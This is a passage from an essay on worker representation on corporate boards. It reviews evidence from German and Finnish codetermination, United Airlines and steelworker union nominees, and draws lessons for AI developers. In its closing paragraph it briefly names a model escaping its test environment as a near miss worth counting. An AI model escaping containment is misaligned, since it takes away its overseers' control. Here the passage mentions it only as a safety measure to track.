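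The older methods are also weaker. Because German law sets workers' share of the seats by headcount, companies where workers hold half the seats differ in size from those where they hold a third, and probably in much else. A company near the 2,000-employee threshold can also cross it by hiring or firing. Later studies of the same threshold disagree even about pay. Harju and colleagues cite one that found wages about 3% lower where workers had half the seats, and another that found them almost 7% higher. In the American study, slow growth may have led to employee ownership rather than resulted from it, since a struggling company might give its staff shares in place of wages.

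Larry Fauver and Michael Fuerst found in 2006 that moderate employee representation was associated with higher market values in Germany, particularly in industries that need close coordination. The companies they studied also differed in other ways, so their study is no more decisive than Gorton and Schmid's, but it makes the 31% discount hard to treat as settled.

### Why the measured effects are small

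One explanation is that a minority of seats carries little power, since shareholders' representatives could outvote the worker directors in all three countries. German unions expected this. *Codetermination and Power in the Workplace* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) describes how they regarded the one-third rule of 1952 as a defeat because they had wanted half the seats everywhere. The economist Jan Svejnar later estimated that wages rose by about 6% in coal and steel, where workers got half the seats in 1951 and shareholders had no tie-breaking vote. He had only industry averages, so the figure is rough, but it fits the idea that power depends on the number of seats.

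Worker directors may also want much the same things as managers. German supervisory boards usually decide unanimously. This could be because worker directors give in, or because the arguments happen before the meeting and managers drop proposals they know will meet opposition. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer lean towards the first explanation, finding that worker directors often defer to shareholders' representatives because staff do better when the company does well. Berthold Huber, a worker director at Siemens, said in 2004 that the aim was to secure the company's long-term future through investment and innovation, which most chief executives would also want.

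Alternatively, workers in these countries may already have had enough influence without board seats. Union agreements covered about 95% of Finnish workers in 1990, and German works councils can negotiate over working hours and sometimes pay. A worker director might add little to these arrangements but a great deal in a country without them.

The German data provide a partial test of this idea, and the results count against it. If worker directors made up for missing unions, they should have raised pay most in industries where few companies had union agreements. The estimated effect there was almost exactly zero, with a margin of about four percentage points either way. The estimated effect on pay was larger where works councils were common, although the difference could easily be chance. These results don't rule the idea out, because even the less unionised German industries had far more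 union coverage than an American AI laboratory.

The small number of seats is probably the best explanation for the small effect on pay, but it doesn't account for the Finnish results, since representatives there had even less formal power. When Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 Finnish representatives in 2020, fewer than one in 20 thought they could influence strategic decisions such as those on production, outsourcing or investment. Anything they achieved must have come mainly from exchanging information with managers.

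### United Airlines

The largest American experiment combined board seats with employee ownership. In July 1994, United Airlines' pilots, machinists and non-union salaried staff accepted cuts in pay and benefits worth almost $5 billion over nearly six years. In return, they received 55% of the company's stock through an employee share plan, which the flight attendants refused to join.

The new board had 12 members. Five were elected by ordinary shareholders, four were independent, and three represented employees, one each for the pilots, the machinists and the salaried staff. The pilots' and machinists' unions each held a single share of a special class of stock that existed mainly to elect that union's director. Employees owned more than half the company but chose only a quarter of the board. Some very large transactions needed either the support of at least one union director or a three-quarters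 vote of the shareholders.

The employee directors had influence, especially over who ran the company. The unions had wanted a new chief executive as part of the deal, and United hired Gerald Greenwald, who had been a senior manager at Chrysler when Douglas Fraser sat on its board. In 1995 United considered buying USAir but dropped the idea, partly because its employees objected. When Greenwald prepared to retire, the unions opposed his deputy, John Edwardson, as his successor, and Edwardson left in 1998. The board instead chose James Goodwin, a United veteran the unions could accept.

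For a few years the plan seemed to work. United's share price more than tripled between the summer of 1994 and late 1997, and relations between staff and managers improved. But employees could generally not sell their shares until they left the company, so most of them had lower pay each month and a gain they could not yet cash in. New recruits also received the lower pay, although they had not voted on the plan.

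The pay cuts ended in 2000, and the pilots wanted back the pay they had given up. That summer many refused to work overtime, and United cancelled thousands of flights. The company then agreed to an immediate raise of more than a fifth. The pilots had a director on the board and a large stake in the airline, but neither prevented this expensive dispute. In October 2001, a month after terrorists hijacked two of United's planes, its chief executive, James Goodwin, warned staff in a letter that the airline could "perish" the following year. The unions demanded that he go, and the board replaced him within weeks.

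United asked the federal government to guarantee $1.8 billion in loans, and filed for bankruptcy five days after the government refused in early December 2002. The employees' shares became worthless. During the bankruptcy, the company ended its pension plans, and the federal insurer that took them over did not cover all the benefits staff had earned. Many employees had therefore lost pay, savings and part of their pension at the same company.

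US Airways had gone bankrupt four months before United, and Delta, Northwest and American Airlines all followed within ten years, so it would be wrong to blame United's bankruptcy on three of its 12 directors. But United's experience shows that owning shares doesn't make staff think like investors when their contract comes up for renewal, and that a board seat can turn the choice of a chief executive into a contest over who is acceptable to the unions.

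The special shares long outlasted the ownership plan. The pilots' and machinists' unions kept theirs through the bankruptcy, and each was still electing a director in the 2020s. An AI developer that wants a lasting staff seat could issue similar shares without asking employees to risk their savings.

### Union nominees in the steel industry

The United Steelworkers used board seats more widely than any other American union. From 1993, it negotiated the right to nominate a director at several large steelmakers, including Bethlehem, LTV and National Steel. The seats were part of long contracts in which the union accepted more flexible working in exchange for job security. It mostly nominated sympathetic outsiders, such as lawyers and academics. They did not have the divided loyalties of a serving union leader, but few had worked in a mill.

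Larry Hunter interviewed directors like these for *Can Strategic Participation Be Institutionalized?* (1998). He returned to the subject with Eileen Appelbaum in *Union Participation in Strategic Decisions of Corporations* (2003), which also covers partnership agreements between unions and companies. Broadly, they found that a seat gave the union better access to top managers and a director who would put workers' concerns to the board, but only limited influence over strategy. A lone nominee who owed duties to all shareholders and could not pass on confidential papers was poorly placed to change the company's direction. The seats worked best where the union also had other ways to take part in decisions and had experts to help it use them.

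LTV, Bethlehem and National Steel all filed for bankruptcy between December 2000 and March 2002. Cheap imports, more efficient rivals and the cost of retired workers' benefits had overwhelmed them, and a single union nominee could hardly have prevented that. These cases can't show what would have happened without the nominees. Unions often win board seats when a company is in trouble and needs concessions, so simply comparing companies with and without union directors would make the directors look harmful even if they helped.

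### Importing one part of a system

American bills that would require worker directors usually take Germany as their model. Strine and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to begin with board seats, which they regard as the top level of the German system. An American worker director would usually have no works council or union to rely on, and would serve alongside directors who owe their legal duty mainly to stockholders.

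They also point to an American precedent, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It promised workers the right to organise, but they think it never delivered, partly because the reforms needed to support it never came. They fear that board seats could also fail to deliver, and that campaigning for them could take effort away from changes that are easier to win.

Strine and his colleagues would make other changes before requiring worker directors. Large companies would have a legal duty to respect all the groups they affect and would publish more about how they treat staff. The board committee that sets executives' pay would become a workforce committee. It would be responsible for fair pay and working conditions throughout the company and could set up works councils. Congress would also make it easier to join a union and allow bargaining across whole industries. If Congress were ready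 to require worker directors sooner, Strine and his colleagues would want these changes made at the same time.

Other scholars draw different conclusions from these differences between countries. In 2020 Dammann and Horst Eidenmüller called codetermination a poor fit for American corporations. Two years later they suggested that imposing it on the 50 or so largest could still be worthwhile as a way to protect democracy from their political influence. That argument doesn't depend on wages or productivity, and it would apply to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and probably to Anthropic.

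The German results on unions and works councils give the transplant argument some support, but that argument is mainly about raising workers' pay and power. A director whose job is to tell the board about a failed safety test needs colleagues who will talk to them and a right to see documents. A single company can arrange both without new federal legislation.

Directors at Anthropic and at OpenAI's for-profit company must already consider more than stockholders' returns, which is one of the missing parts. Neither company has a works council, and as of December 2026 neither is known to have a recognised union.

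### What carries over to an AI developer

The finding that worker directors barely affect pay probably applies to AI researchers too. Jäger and his colleagues describe wages as what a worker could earn elsewhere plus a share of the extra value that the company and its staff create together. A board seat might increase that share, but a researcher with an offer from a competitor can already bargain for a larger share alone. Support staff and product testers have more to gain, because they are easier to replace, their work is easier to automate, and protection from layoffs is the clearest benefit in the Finnish data.

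A board seat probably won't persuade unhappy researchers to stay either. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who can speak up are less likely to leave. In Finland, however, moves to other jobs fell by only 0.7 percentage points a year, and the true effect could range from a 2.7-point fall to a 1.3-point rise.

The European studies are a poor guide to AI developers whose staff hold a lot of equity, because few of the workers studied could have become rich from a higher share price. Faleye and his colleagues found that companies with employee shareholders took fewer risks, but those employees mostly worked for established companies and could lose both their jobs and their savings if the company failed. Staff at a fast-growing AI developer may hold options, which can make them keener on risk because options can multiply in value if a gamble succeeds and can't fall below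 zero if it fails.

The German result on investment is also a reason to doubt that worker directors would slow a company down. If they favour growth and long-term investment, they might vote for more chips and larger data centres at an AI developer. This would be good for jobs, and perhaps for shareholders, but it could also speed up the race to build more powerful models. The evidence is very imprecise and comes from companies with a few dozen employees, so it can't support a forecast for AI developers.

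The weakness of minority seats applies almost fully to AI developers. A founder with most of the votes, or a trust that elects most of the board, has at least as much control as the shareholders in the European studies had. A worker director at Meta would have less chance of winning a vote than one at a German steelmaker, where workers hold half the seats. United's union directors were also a minority, and their influence came largely from the unions' ability to ground the airline. AI researchers can similarly threaten to resign together, whether or not they have a director on the board.

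The studies offer the least evidence on harm to outsiders. They measure wages, profits, investment and jobs, which matter to people inside the company or to its owners. Those figures might not change if a worker director stopped a dangerous release, and a director could raise productivity by 7% without ever asking whether a model might help someone attack a hospital. The most hopeful finding for safety is that a formal channel between staff and managers seems to have changed decisions in Finland, even though few representatives had a vote. It is unknown whether such a channel would carry warnings about harm to the public as effectively as it carries warnings about layoffs.

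An AI developer that creates a worker seat should therefore plan how to judge it before the first election. For the two years before and after the election, it could record how long staff warnings took to reach the board, how many serious problems directors heard about from someone other than a manager, and how often managers changed a proposal after the board questioned it. An outside researcher should keep the record, because both the managers and the worker director will want to look good.

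One company's record would still be weak evidence, since a new chief executive or a frightening incident could change the same numbers. If several developers created seats in different years, researchers could compare early adopters with later ones, as Blandhol and colleagues did in Norway. Catastrophes are too rare to compare, so researchers would have to count near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment or a team skipping a test. Companies would need to agree on what counts as a near miss and report near misses whether or not they had a worker director.
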